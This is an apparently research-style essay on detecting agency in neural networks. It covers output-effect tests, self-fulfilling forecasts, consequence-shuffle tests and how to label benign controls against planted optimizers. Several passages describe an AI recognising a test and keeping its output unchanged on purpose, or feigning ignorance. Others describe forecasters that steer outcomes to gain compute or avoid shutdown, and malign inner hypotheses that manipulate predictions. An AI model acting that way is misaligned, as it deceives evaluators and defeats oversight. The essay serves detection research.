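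In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, while going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes the mechanism so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left.

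The method also cuts the system's output off from everything it affects and checks whether the system still responds to the change, because a response alone is not enough to count as agency. If the mouse's choice no longer moved it anywhere, the mouse would have no reason to care where the cheese was. A system that kept responding would have some reason other than the effects of its output, so the method would not label that output a decision.

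Similarly, cutting a causal link distinguishes goals from means. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it valued the position only as a way to get the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals if five assumptions hold. One is that every agent chooses the best available policy after every change. The controller that opens left with probability 0.74 violates this assumption, because always opening left would flood the field more often. The results for the gate below are therefore calculated from the example's numbers, not derived from the theorem.

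### Swapping the channels and reversing the motor

The obvious way to apply this criterion to the gate is to swap what left and right do. Suppose that engineers rebuild the channels so that left floods the field with probability 0.2 and right floods it with probability 0.8, and that both networks receive this information. The controller's messages about the gate become

left: 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

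right: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4

so it opens left with probability 0.26, down from 0.74. It has adapted, as an agent should. But the station computes the same messages. Its reading still points to a flood, and a flood now points to the right-hand setting, so its probability for left also drops to 0.26. A tester who treated any change as a sign of agency would raise a false alarm on the station.

The alarm is false because the swap changed what the station's evidence means. The gate's setting is the controller's output, but the station only infers it. Cutting the link between an output and its effects, as Kenton and colleagues do, would expose the mistake. The station's report would still move to 0.26 if nobody received it. By contrast, if the controller's output no longer moved the gate, neither output would make a flood more likely, and the probability of left would return to 0.5.

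An output-effect test avoids the problem by changing what a network's output causes while holding the evidence fixed, then checking whether the output changes. This version is a proposal based on the criterion in "Discovering Agents". To make the comparison fair, suppose the station's output also sets a second gate, on a second field, to whatever setting the station infers for the first. The engineers then reverse the motor that each network controls, so that an output of "left" opens the gate to the right. They leave the first gate, its field and the sensor reading unchanged.

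The station still gives "left" a probability of 0.74, because the reading predicts the first gate as well as it did before. The controller's probability for "left" drops to 0.26, because an output of "left" now leads to a flood only 20% of the time.

| Probability of the output "left" | At the start | Channels swapped | Motor reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Controller that treats reward as evidence | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
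| Controller with a softmax over expected reward | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Controller that maximizes expected reward | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed habit that cannot adapt | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The change has to be large enough to alter the best choice. If opening left flooded the field with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, and opening right still did so with probability 0.2, the maximizing controller would keep opening left every time. Reversing the motor makes the best choice the worst one, so it is a more reliable test than a small adjustment.

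The test will also pass a network that gives wishful reports, because the network isn't choosing them for their effects. Comparing the reports with the gate's actual setting would reveal the bias.

### Telling the network about the change

A network can respond only to changes it can learn about. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, so by itself it isn't an agent under their definition. If its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

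The same applies to most networks trained by reinforcement learning. Their weights are frozen after training, so the policy won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The network in the last row of the table is an example. It may have learned to open left because left flooded the field during training, but it now opens left regardless of the effect, so the output-effect test will miss it. It can still cause floods very reliably as long as nobody changes the gate.

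If the network accepts descriptions of its situation as input, the tester can tell it that the motor now runs backwards. Before testing whether its output changes, she should ask it to predict where the gate will go after each output. If its predictions are wrong, an unchanged output provides no evidence either way.

The notice can also change an honest network's output. Given a notice that one motor is reversed, a station may assign some probability to the first gate's channels having been altered too. If that probability is 0.1, its answer becomes 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26, or about 0.69. The notice should therefore state that the first gate is unchanged. Unfamiliar text may also change the output, so the tester should compare the result with that of a similar notice about something irrelevant, such as the motor's colour.

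An agent might also recognize the notice as a test and keep its output the same on purpose. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Faking a result would be harder if the network learned about the reversed motor from its own records of what followed each output, but those records must not contain new evidence about the first gate.

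The other way to give a network information about the new conditions is to retrain it under them. This can expose the fixed habit, since training that rewards floods will now produce the opposite habit. But the result depends on the training process as well as the network, and retraining changes the weights the tester wanted to examine.

Retraining can also produce a false positive. In a common reinforcement learning design, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues score the critic only on the squared error of its predictions, yet their method classifies it as an agent whose goal is a good score. By the same reasoning, a station counts as an agent if the diagram includes its training score, because it would learn to report differently if the scoring rule changed. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge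 that the classification depends on which variables the diagram includes. To test whether a forecaster has goals about floods, a tester should keep the scoring rule fixed and change only what the forecasts cause outside scoring.

She also has to keep the training data fixed. One of their examples is a content recommender that learns from a model's predictions of what a user will click on, not from the clicks themselves. This is meant to remove any reason to change the user's opinions. But if the model is trained on past users' data, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the data, then the model, and finally the recommendations. The system would appear to adapt to its own influence.

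### Forecasts that affect what they predict

The station's task is easy in one respect because its report can't change where the first gate already is. Many forecasts do affect the events they describe. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make the predicted event less likely, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because she is forecast to win. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts both cases as performative prediction.

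A bank run shows why this matters for the output-effect test. Suppose that a newspaper publishes a network's forecast q of the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and that depositors read it. With invented numbers, the probability of a run is then

f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

An honest forecaster has to announce a number that is still correct after the announcement, so it needs q = 0.1 + 0.8q, whose only solution is 0.5. If the newspaper stops publishing the forecast and depositors who hear nothing stay calm, the probability and the honest forecast both fall to 0.1. The tester has changed only what the output causes, and the output has changed too. If she applied the rule that worked for the gate, she would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was an agent.

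The forecaster doesn't need to represent its influence on the outcome. Suppose it starts at 0.1, and after each round its developers retrain it on how often runs occurred. Its forecasts rise to 0.18, then 0.244, and continue towards 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges like this when the loss function is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. They call the end point performatively stable, meaning the model is the best one for the data it produces.

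Stability differs from performative optimality, which means having the lowest possible loss when the forecast's influence on the outcome is counted. In the bank example, the loss is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a run as 1 and no run as 0. The honest forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Announcing 0 makes a run happen 10% of the time and announcing 1 makes it happen 90% of the time, so each has a loss of only 0.1. The honest forecast has the highest loss of any forecast because it leaves the outcome as uncertain as possible.

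A forecaster that announced 0 or 1 for this reason would be searching over outcomes, even though its designers had asked only for accuracy. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the problem is general. A strictly proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts most when forecasts have no influence on the outcome, but they prove that for every such rule there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is not honest.

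They also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was off by 0.10 on average, measured as a distance between probability distributions. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds that when outcomes move towards the forecast, a score-maximizing expert exaggerates, making forecasts above one half too high and those below it too low. In his model, penalties for misreporting reduce the exaggeration but don't remove it.

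The output-effect test can't separate this forecaster from the honest one, because both move to 0.1 when the newspaper stops publishing. Comparing forecasts with results would separate them here, because runs follow half of the honest forecaster's forecasts of 0.5 but only 90% of the other's forecasts of 1. But that check isn't enough in general. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data while making forecasts that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

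### Removing the false alarm

One remedy is for the tester to set the published forecast, q, herself and ask the network for the probability of a run given that announcement. The honest answers are 0.1 when q is 0, 0.5 when q is 0.5 and 0.9 when q is 1. She does not publish the answers, but she varies what they will cause, for example whether they go to a regulator afterwards or are filed away. An honest forecaster's answers should stay the same.

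LawZero's designers plan to train their system with questions of this form. In Fornasiere and colleagues' phrasing, the question is how probable an event would be if the system were to output q, regardless of what it would really have answered. Code outside the Predictor can then search for a value of q for which the Predictor's answer is also q. In the bank example, that value is 0.5.

Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. A network with the goal of causing a run could also give false answers. If it gave 0.9 for every q, the surrounding code would publish 0.9, and the true probability of a run would rise to 0.82. The tester can catch this by publishing values chosen at random and counting the runs that follow each one. Doing this with a real bank could cause a run, so she would need to use a simulation or have the network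 predict a harmless event instead.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes an older design, a question-answering system that chooses each answer as if nobody would read it. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains, a subsystem occasionally erases the answer before anyone sees it, and the system learns to predict what happens in those cases. For the bank, it would always predict a 0.1 probability of a run. That answer wouldn't change in an output-effect test, but it would be wrong whenever the newspaper printed it, because publishing 0.1 raises the probability to 0.18.

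The tester can instead leave the forecast's influence alone and change only what the network would gain or lose from the outcome. In one trial, she tells the network that a run would lead its developer to give it more computing power. In another, she tells it that a run would lead its developer to shut it down. Depositors react as before, so the honest forecast is 0.5 both times. A forecaster that wanted the computing power and didn't want to be shut down would announce 1 in the first trial and 0 in the second.

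This test works only if the gains provide no evidence about the outcome. If the depositors stood to gain from a run, they would be quicker to start one, and an honest forecast would rise. It is safer to give the gain to someone who can't influence the bank. The test would also miss a forecaster that steers toward runs no matter who benefits. That forecaster would announce 1 in both trials, and the tester would have to notice that runs followed only 90% of the time.

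### Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

The bank with f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q has only one honest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe another bank where the probability of a run after an announcement of q is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of those three forecasts comes true. Counting runs can't show that one is more honest than another. A forecaster that always picked 0.9 would have a perfect record but would make runs nine times as likely as if it had always picked 0.1.

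A network that consistently chooses 0.9 may have a preference for it, but ordinary updating can produce the same result. If a network repeatedly replaces its forecast with the observed frequency, a starting forecast of 0.7 will move to 0.718 and eventually to 0.9, while one of 0.5 will move to 0.476 and eventually to 0.1. The starting point determines the outcome, as it did for the mean-field algorithm that settled on either the battery or the alternator.

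Even a benign rule for choosing among self-consistent forecasts can have serious effects. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. For this bank, that is 0.6, the closest to even odds, which makes a run six times as likely as a forecast of 0.1 would. A forecaster that chose the self-consistent forecast with the smallest squared error would avoid 0.6 and rank 0.1 and 0.9 equally.

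The tester can look for a preference by rewording the question. A network that is merely biased towards high numbers will output 0.9 whether she asks for the probability that the bank suffers a run or the probability that it survives. A network that prefers runs will output 0.9 for the first question and 0.1 for the second. If she can also reset the network's starting point, she can check whether its choice changes accordingly.

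She can then take 20 such banks and toss a fair coin for each one to decide whether a third party will profit from a run or from the bank's survival. The three self-consistent forecasts are the same either way. If the network's choices are unrelated to the profits, the chance that it chooses the forecast that favours the third party for all 20 banks is at most about one in a million. That result would be strong evidence of a preference, although the network might prefer something that is only correlated with the profits.

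### Consequence-invariance

LawZero has a formal version of the idea that a forecaster should be indifferent to what its forecasts bring about. Bengio and colleagues define it using operations they call consequence shuffles. A shuffle σ rearranges the possible futures, pairing each possible world with another that has the same past and is equally probable under the prior. It then translates every question about the original futures into the matching question about the rearranged ones. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answer to both:

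Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The exact posterior has this property. A shuffle doesn't change the evidence, which is in the past, or the prior probabilities, so every term in Bayes' rule stays the same.

LawZero applies the requirement to training rather than to the finished network. The training objective has to give a predictor and its shuffled version the same score, and each training update has to be equally probable for both. An objective that rewarded a predictor for bringing about floods would fail this requirement. If two predictors were equally accurate, but one led to a flood and the other to an equally probable dry field, the objective would score the first higher. After a shuffle that exchanged the two futures, it would score the second higher.

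Bengio and colleagues show how this limits steering with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The predictor outputs a probability that the next step goes right, and if that probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, the marker moves right with that probability. Left and right are mirror images, so an invariant predictor that outputs 0.7 at position 3 must output 0.3 at position −3. Steering the marker toward position 10 would require a high probability at both positions, which violates the condition. But a predictor could steer the marker toward position 0 from both sides and still satisfy the condition.

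They describe the condition as a specification "rather than a practical black-box test", because a tester can expose a violation only by finding a shuffle that moves the events in question. Using the condition to test a finished network is therefore an adaptation, but in a small enough world the tester can construct the shuffle herself.

Suppose an operator will set tomorrow's gate at random, choosing left with whatever probability the network announces. Any probability the network announces will therefore be correct. In the tester's world, announcements of q and 1 − q are equally probable beforehand, so left and right each have probability 0.5. As at the start, left floods the field with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. The shuffle swaps left with right, flooded with dry, and each announcement q with 1 − q.

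| Tomorrow | Prior | After the shuffle | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and flooded | 0.4 | Right and dry | 0.4 |
| Left and dry | 0.1 | Right and flooded | 0.1 |
| Right and flooded | 0.1 | Left and dry | 0.1 |
| Right and dry | 0.4 | Left and flooded | 0.4 |

An invariant network must give left and right the same probability, so it outputs 0.5. A network biased towards floods will output more than 0.5, and one biased towards dry fields will output less. Both will fail the test, even though their forecasts come true. Shuffling doesn't affect the station's report about the first gate, because the sensor reading is already in the past.

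The tester needs to know the prior, which is realistic for a world she has built but not for a network trained on human text. The shuffle has to preserve every relevant relationship, including the effects of the announcement, and the network has to understand both versions of the question. She also needs to allow for ordinary mistakes. A network that had wrongly learned that gates are usually on left would announce more than 0.5 even if it had no preference for floods. Repeating the test with the roles of left and right reversed would help distinguish this error from such a preference.

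Passing proves little by itself. A network that gives 0.5 to every question is invariant but useless, and a network whose goal looks the same after the shuffle will also pass. The result also doesn't settle whether training met LawZero's condition, because a network starts with random weights that almost certainly treat some matching futures differently, and invariant training may leave some of those differences in place.

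### The order in which to run the tests

The tests that leave the network's weights unchanged come first. Retraining comes last because it takes a lot of compute and produces a different network. The tester can skip the three forecasting tests if the output can't affect what the network predicts. This order is a proposal, and the expected results come from the examples above, not from experiments on trained networks.

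| Test | Inference | Search over outcomes | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask the network what its output now causes | Predicts the new effect | Predicts the new effect | An agent may feign ignorance |
| 2. Output-effect test with the evidence fixed | Stays at 0.74 | Moves from 0.74 to 0.26 | False alarm on self-fulfilling forecasts; misses fixed habits and agents that recognize the test |
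| 3. Fix the announcement, ask for the conditional forecast and vary what the answer causes | Gives 0.1 + 0.8q and doesn't move | Answers differ from the observed frequencies or change with their effects | Checking the answers requires publishing forecasts at random |
| 4. Change who gains from the outcome | Stays at 0.5 | Moves towards the outcome that benefits the favoured party | Misses goals unrelated to the gains; false alarm if the gains are evidence |
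| 5. Offer several forecasts that would each come true, and vary who gains | Choice follows a starting point or a fixed rule | Choice follows the gains | A fixed preference can look like a fixed rule |
| 6. Consequence shuffle in a world with a known prior | Gives matching answers | Favours one of two matching futures | False alarm on ordinary bias; misses goals that the shuffle leaves unchanged |
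| 7. Retrain with the output's effects changed, but with the same data and scoring rule | Learns the same answers | Learns a different policy if training rewards outcomes | Judges the training process; false alarm if the data or the score changes too |

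## Labelling networks that are hard to classify

A tester can call an alarm false only if she knows that the network is benign. In an invented example, she runs a detector on 100 networks she believes are benign, and it flags 24. If 20 of the 24 are of a disputable kind and she excludes them, the false-positive rate drops from 24% to 5% (4 of 80), even though the detector hasn't changed.

Writing the labelling rules before running the detector prevents the tester from fitting them to the results. The tester labels each network as a benign control, a positive or a member of a separate group. A positive searches over outcomes, so failing to flag one counts as a miss. The tester reports results for the separate group but leaves them out of both error rates. The rules proposed here depend mainly on whether a network scores its possible outputs by the outcomes they would lead to.

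### Samplers that learn from a reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object one piece at a time and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a score called the reward. If the objects are hypotheses and the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the network samples from the posterior.

Take the car for which a bad battery alone was more probable than either of two pairs of faults. The network starts with an empty list and adds one fault at a time. It has states (the partial lists), actions (adding a fault), a policy and a reward, just as a reinforcement-learning agent does. Ordinary reinforcement learning would teach it to name the battery every time, because that list has the highest reward. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning also rewards the policy for keeping its choices random:

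value = E[ Σ (reward + λ × entropy of the policy) ]

If λ is 1 and the final reward is the logarithm of the list's score, this almost produces the right sampler. But the network can build each pair of faults in two orders and the battery list in only one, so it samples the pairs too often.

| List of faults | Posterior | Possible orders | Sampled without a correction | Sampled with the correction |
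|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.40 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Alternator and starter | 0.30 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| Alternator and fuse | 0.30 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.30 |

Researchers had concluded from this bias that the two methods agree only when each object can be built in just one order. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) proves that they agree in general once each step has the right reward. The correction uses a backward policy, which gives the probability of each possible previous list given the current one. It adds the logarithm of that probability to the reward for the step. Here, either fault in a pair is equally likely to have come last, so each order has weight 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, and the two orders together restore the correct 0.3. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) reports further equivalences,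 including one between a widely used GFlowNet loss and an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Tiapkin and colleagues also show what the value of a policy π measures:

value(π) = log Z − KL(construction paths under π ‖ target paths)

where Z is the total reward of all the objects. When the reward is the prior times the likelihood, Z is the total probability of the evidence. The right side is then the ELBO from variational inference, with the order of construction treated as part of the hypothesis. Maximizing this value and approximating the posterior are the same task.

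One can still argue that such a network is an agent. Tiapkin and colleagues trained GFlowNets with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and on small grids the algorithm converged faster than three established GFlowNet methods that used the same fixed backward policy. A probe might also read from the network's state which faults it will add next, much as probes read moves from a Sokoban-playing network.

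However, the network's actions change only the list. The car does not change while the network builds the list, and the reward does not depend on what happens afterwards. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) links GFlowNets to evaluating a policy that acts at random, which involves no maximizing. A GFlowNet that samples hypotheses in proportion to prior times likelihood is therefore a benign control. The tester should check its samples against the exact posterior on a problem small enough for that posterior to be computed. Lowering λ, with the step rewards scaled to match, only concentrates the samples on the more probable hypotheses and does not change the label.

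Changing a network's reward can change its label. In one experiment by Tiapkin and colleagues, a GFlowNet built molecules, and its reward was based on a model's prediction of how well each molecule would bind to a certain protein. This network can't be a benign control, because it isn't inferring explanations for evidence and its score reflects what someone wants a molecule to do. It may also apply a learned score to designs without representing what will follow from proposing one, so it isn't a clear positive either and belongs in the separate group.

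### Choosing what to compute, ask or measure

Some networks choose which evidence to gather next. A common way to score a possible test a is by its expected information gain:

EIG(a) = entropy(current posterior) − E[ entropy(posterior after the result of a) ]

Suppose a car won't start, and a flat battery and a faulty starter are equally likely causes. Turning the key will raise the probability of one cause to 0.8, whether the car clicks or stays silent. Switching on the headlights will raise it to 0.9, whether or not they light. The expected information gains are 0.19 and 0.37 nats, so a network that ranks tests by expected information gain will choose the headlights.

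The score doesn't favour either cause, and it has no term for whether the car runs again. But the network does compare its possible outputs by their effects, specifically how much each would sharpen the posterior. If someone disconnected the headlights and entered that into the network, it would select the key instead, so an output-effect test would flag it.

The search for information can also conflict with what people want. Suppose cranking the engine for a full minute would identify the fault with certainty but burn out the starter. The network would choose this test because its expected gain of 0.69 nats is the highest possible. A network that planned several tests ahead might protect the starter, because later tests would need it. It would then favour one condition of the car over another as a means of getting information.

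A network that chooses experiments by the information they will yield is a positive, even if it has no other goal, because theorists already describe such systems as agents. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), for example, cites several papers on "universal knowledge-seeking agents". A network that chooses questions to put to people is also a positive, since a question takes up someone's time and may prompt them to act. A network that only picks records from a fixed archive goes in the separate group, because its choice affects only what it reads next.

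Many inference networks choose only what to compute, such as which hypothesis to examine next, which part of an image to process again, or when to stop. LawZero's Explainer makes such a choice when it proposes hypotheses for the Predictor to judge. Even when expected information gain guides these choices, the networks are benign controls, because all the evidence has already arrived and the choices change only the network's own estimate.

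The exception is a network that chooses computations for their physical side effects. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski (2021) lists models that learn row-hammer attacks among his concerns in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. Such an attack reads the same memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their contents. A network that chose its computations to cause such changes would be a positive.

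The system in LawZero's design does not choose experiments. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues want it to average over both rather than look for an experiment that would decide between them.

### Predicting someone else's plans

Other networks infer what a person or machine wants, or predict what it will do next. In inverse planning, a network considers each goal that someone might have, works out what a person with that goal would do, and applies Bayes' rule:

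P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a network observes a stranger operating the irrigation gate, where left floods the field with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. She values either a flood or a dry field at ln 9, and the network initially gives each goal a probability of 0.5. It finds the likelihoods by running the softmax controller's calculation once for each goal. The probability that she opens left is 0.79 if she wants a flood and 0.21 if she wants a dry field. After she opens left three times, the network assigns a probability of 0.98 to her wanting a flood and predicts a probability of 0.78 that she will open left again.

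A detector that finds this calculation has found real planning, because the network scores gate settings by whether they flood the field. But the goal is the stranger's, and the detector wrongly attributes it to the network.

The tester can check whether a goal belongs to the network or to the stranger by changing the evidence, because the network's own goal should not depend on whom it is watching. If she replaces the three lefts with three rights, the network's probability that the stranger wants a flood should drop to 0.02. If she adds a second stranger who always opens right, the network should represent two opposite goals at once.

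Bengio and colleagues also apply their separation of claims from facts to goals, so they treat a statement of what someone wants as evidence about that person.

But training may produce an agent more easily in a network that predicts goal-driven agents. Demski points out that such a network must already describe goals and planning. An agent inside it could reuse those parts, so it might need little extra description. In the gate example, the network already contains a complete calculation of how to flood a field.

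Someone can also use a forecast as an action. Fornasiere and colleagues say this is why language models often behave like agents, because they imitate text written by humans, who are agents. Suppose an engineer connects the network's forecast of the stranger's next move to a second gate on another field, then reverses the second gate's motor. If the network is predicting what she will do at her own gate, its probability for "left" stays at 0.78, and it is copying her even if the copied move floods a field. If it is predicting what she would do at the second gate, the probability drops to 0.22, because she would now need to choose right to cause a flood. The system is then choosing outputs on her behalf for their effects.

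A network that only reports goals or forecasts is a benign control. An alarm on it would be correct if taken to mean "this network contains planning" but false if taken to mean "this network pursues goals", so the tester should record which meaning is used. A network whose forecasts only copy someone's actions goes in the separate group, but one that acts in that person's place and adapts to the effects is a positive.

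### Hypotheses that are themselves agents

The hypotheses used in inference can also contain agents with goals of their own. The best-known argument about this concerns the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains that this prior gives weight to every program that outputs a string of symbols, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. To predict what comes next, one takes the weighted average of the predictions from programs that have matched the observations so far.

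The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be malign, and *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* traces the later debate to that post. Some short programs simulate a universe with simple laws, where intelligent beings may eventually evolve. These beings might work out that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make decisions, and that their own universe's output is one of the hypotheses. They could make this output match the other world's observations so that their program kept its weight, then make it predict something false when a decision arose that they wanted to influence.

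The true hypothesis may not outweigh such a program, because it has to specify the laws of physics and then pick out one camera on one planet, which takes many bits. Christiano argues that the beings' program may need fewer bits because the beings work out for themselves which observations to imitate. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits and the beings' program takes 990, the beings' program starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight. This ratio stays the same as long as both predict every observation correctly. When the beings then make a false prediction, the weighted average of the two gives the true observation a probability of 1 in 1,025.

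Solomonoff prediction has a guaranteed limit on its total error. In a discussion of Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), one commenter notes that the total can't exceed the length in bits of the best program, even in a version of the method that a computer could run. Another replies that agents among the hypotheses could stay within this limit and choose when to make their errors. The invented numbers support the reply, since the limit is 1,000 bits and the one false prediction adds only log₂ 1,025, or about 10 bits, to the total.

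Other objections concern whether the beings could get this far. They can't observe their program's output, so it is unclear how they would control it. Christiano answers that they could try many possible output channels with little effort. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that they would have to understand the prior with much less computing power than it takes to use it. According to a reply to the post, such gaps are common because algorithms of very different efficiency often solve the same problem. Wyeth used to think there was no attack at all, because if the prior gave significant weight to the possibility that it was in a simulation, its users should too. He has since changed his mind "somewhat".

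The universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody can run it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) points out that the argument relies on this limit and that practical approximations could be harmless. But in a reply to Demski's post, the user evhub says that a neural network's built-in bias towards certain solutions could be malign even if the universal prior weren't.

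In Demski's own argument, which does not need simulated universes, a rich enough space of hypotheses will contain some malign optimizers. Some of these will score very well, and training searches for hypotheses that do, so it might select one. Demski thinks the core problem is that nobody has a strong argument to rule this out. Preferring short descriptions may not help, for the same reason that applies to networks that predict agents. Penalizing slow computation may not help either, because people produce each response with a bounded amount of computation, and an agent could spread a harmful calculation over a long run.

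Demski also considers a safeguard that keeps, say, the 100 best hypotheses and answers only when they agree. If one of the 100 is always right and benign, no malign hypothesis can make the system give a wrong answer. But a malign hypothesis can still disagree, which makes the system ask a person for feedback. His example is a self-driving car that asks for help in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. One respondent suggests choosing questions by a form of Bayesian active learning, which would meet most of his criticisms, but agrees that inner optimizers would still control when the system asks.

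Bengio and colleagues extend their argument about rare patterns of error to a hidden strategic actor in the Predictor's explanations. The argument does not cover a case where the exact posterior favours a hypothesis with such an actor, because an accurate Predictor would then favour it without making an error. For that case, they assume separately that the guardrail would keep the risk acceptable.

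A harmful prediction does not prove that the predictor contains an agent. Another commenter on Demski's post, johnswentworth, imagines a villain called Dr Nefarious who knows that people will ask a model what he is going to do. If the model predicts him correctly, he can choose his behaviour to influence whoever relies on the prediction. The commenter concludes that the problem may be what people asked the model to do.

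In a validation study, a network's label depends on what the tester knows about its hypotheses. A network that judges whether a flat battery or a faulty starter is keeping a car from starting is a benign control. A network that considers whether a thief disabled the car is also a benign control, because that hypothesis describes an agent but has no control over the prediction. If the hypotheses are programs or parts of a network that could plan, and the tester can't inspect them, the network goes in a separate group.

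If a researcher has deliberately added a program that chooses predictions for their effects, the network is a positive once that program has enough weight to control the output. Suppose the program starts with a probability of 1% and gives each event that occurs a probability of 0.99, while the only other hypothesis gives each one 0.9. After 50 events, the program's probability rises to 54% without any retraining. The label should therefore include the stage of the run it applies to. Early in the run, while the program has little influence, the network belongs in the separate group.

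### Unequal error weights and single answers

To see what double weight on one class does to a classifier's reports, let p be the correct probability of a flat battery and r the network's report. If training multiplies the loss on flat batteries by w, it minimizes

−w p log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r)

and the best report is

r = w p / (w p + 1 − p)

Doubling the weight therefore doubles the odds. When the car clicks, the correct odds of a flat battery are 4 to 1, but the network outputs 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.80. A network with no extra weight would also output 0.89 if it had been trained on cases from a town where flat batteries were twice as common as faulty starters.

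The extra weight may correct a bias in the training data. Suppose the two faults are equally common, but the training data contain twice as many faulty starters as flat batteries. A network trained without weights would output a 0.67 probability of a flat battery for the clicking car. Doubling the weight on flat batteries would restore the correct value of 0.80.

The tester should therefore compare the reports with the correct posterior for the cars the network will be used on. If the two match, the network is a benign control, whatever weights its training used. If they differ because someone wanted the network to favour one answer, the network belongs in the separate group. It has a preference by LawZero's standard, but it doesn't need to search over outcomes, because the factor of two stays the same even if nobody acts on the report.

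Networks that give a single answer can also be hard to classify. Suppose a network labels scans "tumour" or "clear", and its designers decide that missing a tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm. "Tumour" is then the answer with the least expected harm whenever its probability exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. A network that picks the more probable answer uses a threshold of 50%, which gives the two errors equal weight. If it also computes an accurate posterior, it is a benign control. A network with the 9% threshold goes in the separate group, because its designers chose the threshold based on the consequences of errors but the network itself applies a fixed rule.

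A network that itself works out the consequences of its answers is a positive. It might predict what the doctor would do after each answer and how the patient would fare, then give the answer that leads to the better result. It could answer "clear" for a probable tumour because it expected the operation to do more harm than the disease. If the doctor no longer used its answers to decide whether to operate, it could switch to "tumour" for the same scan.

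## Building benign controls that match the planted optimizers

A benign control is useful because of what it shares with the planted optimizers. A network that diagnoses car faults and a single-pass image classifier are both benign, but only the first can show whether a detector misclassifies inference as agency. Researchers in other fields have used controls for the same purpose, and they drew wrong conclusions from some of them.

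### What a negative control is for

A negative control is a test case that can't contain the effect a method is meant to detect. If the method detects the effect anyway, something else must be producing at least some of its results.

Suppose people who take a certain vitamin have 30% fewer heart attacks than people who don't. If they also have 30% fewer injuries from falling branches, which the vitamin can't prevent, they probably differ from the rest in some other way, such as being more careful, and that difference may also explain why they have fewer heart attacks. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, recommended such checks for observational studies, where an association is easily mistaken for an effect.

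The check works only if the hidden difference affects both outcomes. *Negative controls and how to use them* lists this among its key assumptions and advises researchers to state in advance which biases they expect and in which direction. Another article, *Negative controls*, warns that a control can mislead by showing an association for reasons that don't affect the main result, or by showing none because two biases cancel out. The second problem could easily arise with agency detectors. If iteration raises a detector's score and an easy task lowers it, a control that iterates on an easy task may not be flagged, while one that iterates on a hard task would be.

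*Chapter 18 Method Validity*, from a handbook by OHDSI, a network of health-data researchers, recommends testing a method on questions with known answers. These are either negative controls, where researchers believe there is no effect, or positive controls. For an agency detector, benign controls serve as the negative controls and planted optimizers as the positive ones.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task to test probes. A probe may predict parts of speech from a language model's activations because the activations encode them, or because the probe learned them from its training examples. To separate these explanations, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from a set of 45 and trained the same kind of probe to predict the tags. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing each word's tag.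 A probe's selectivity is the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on random tags.

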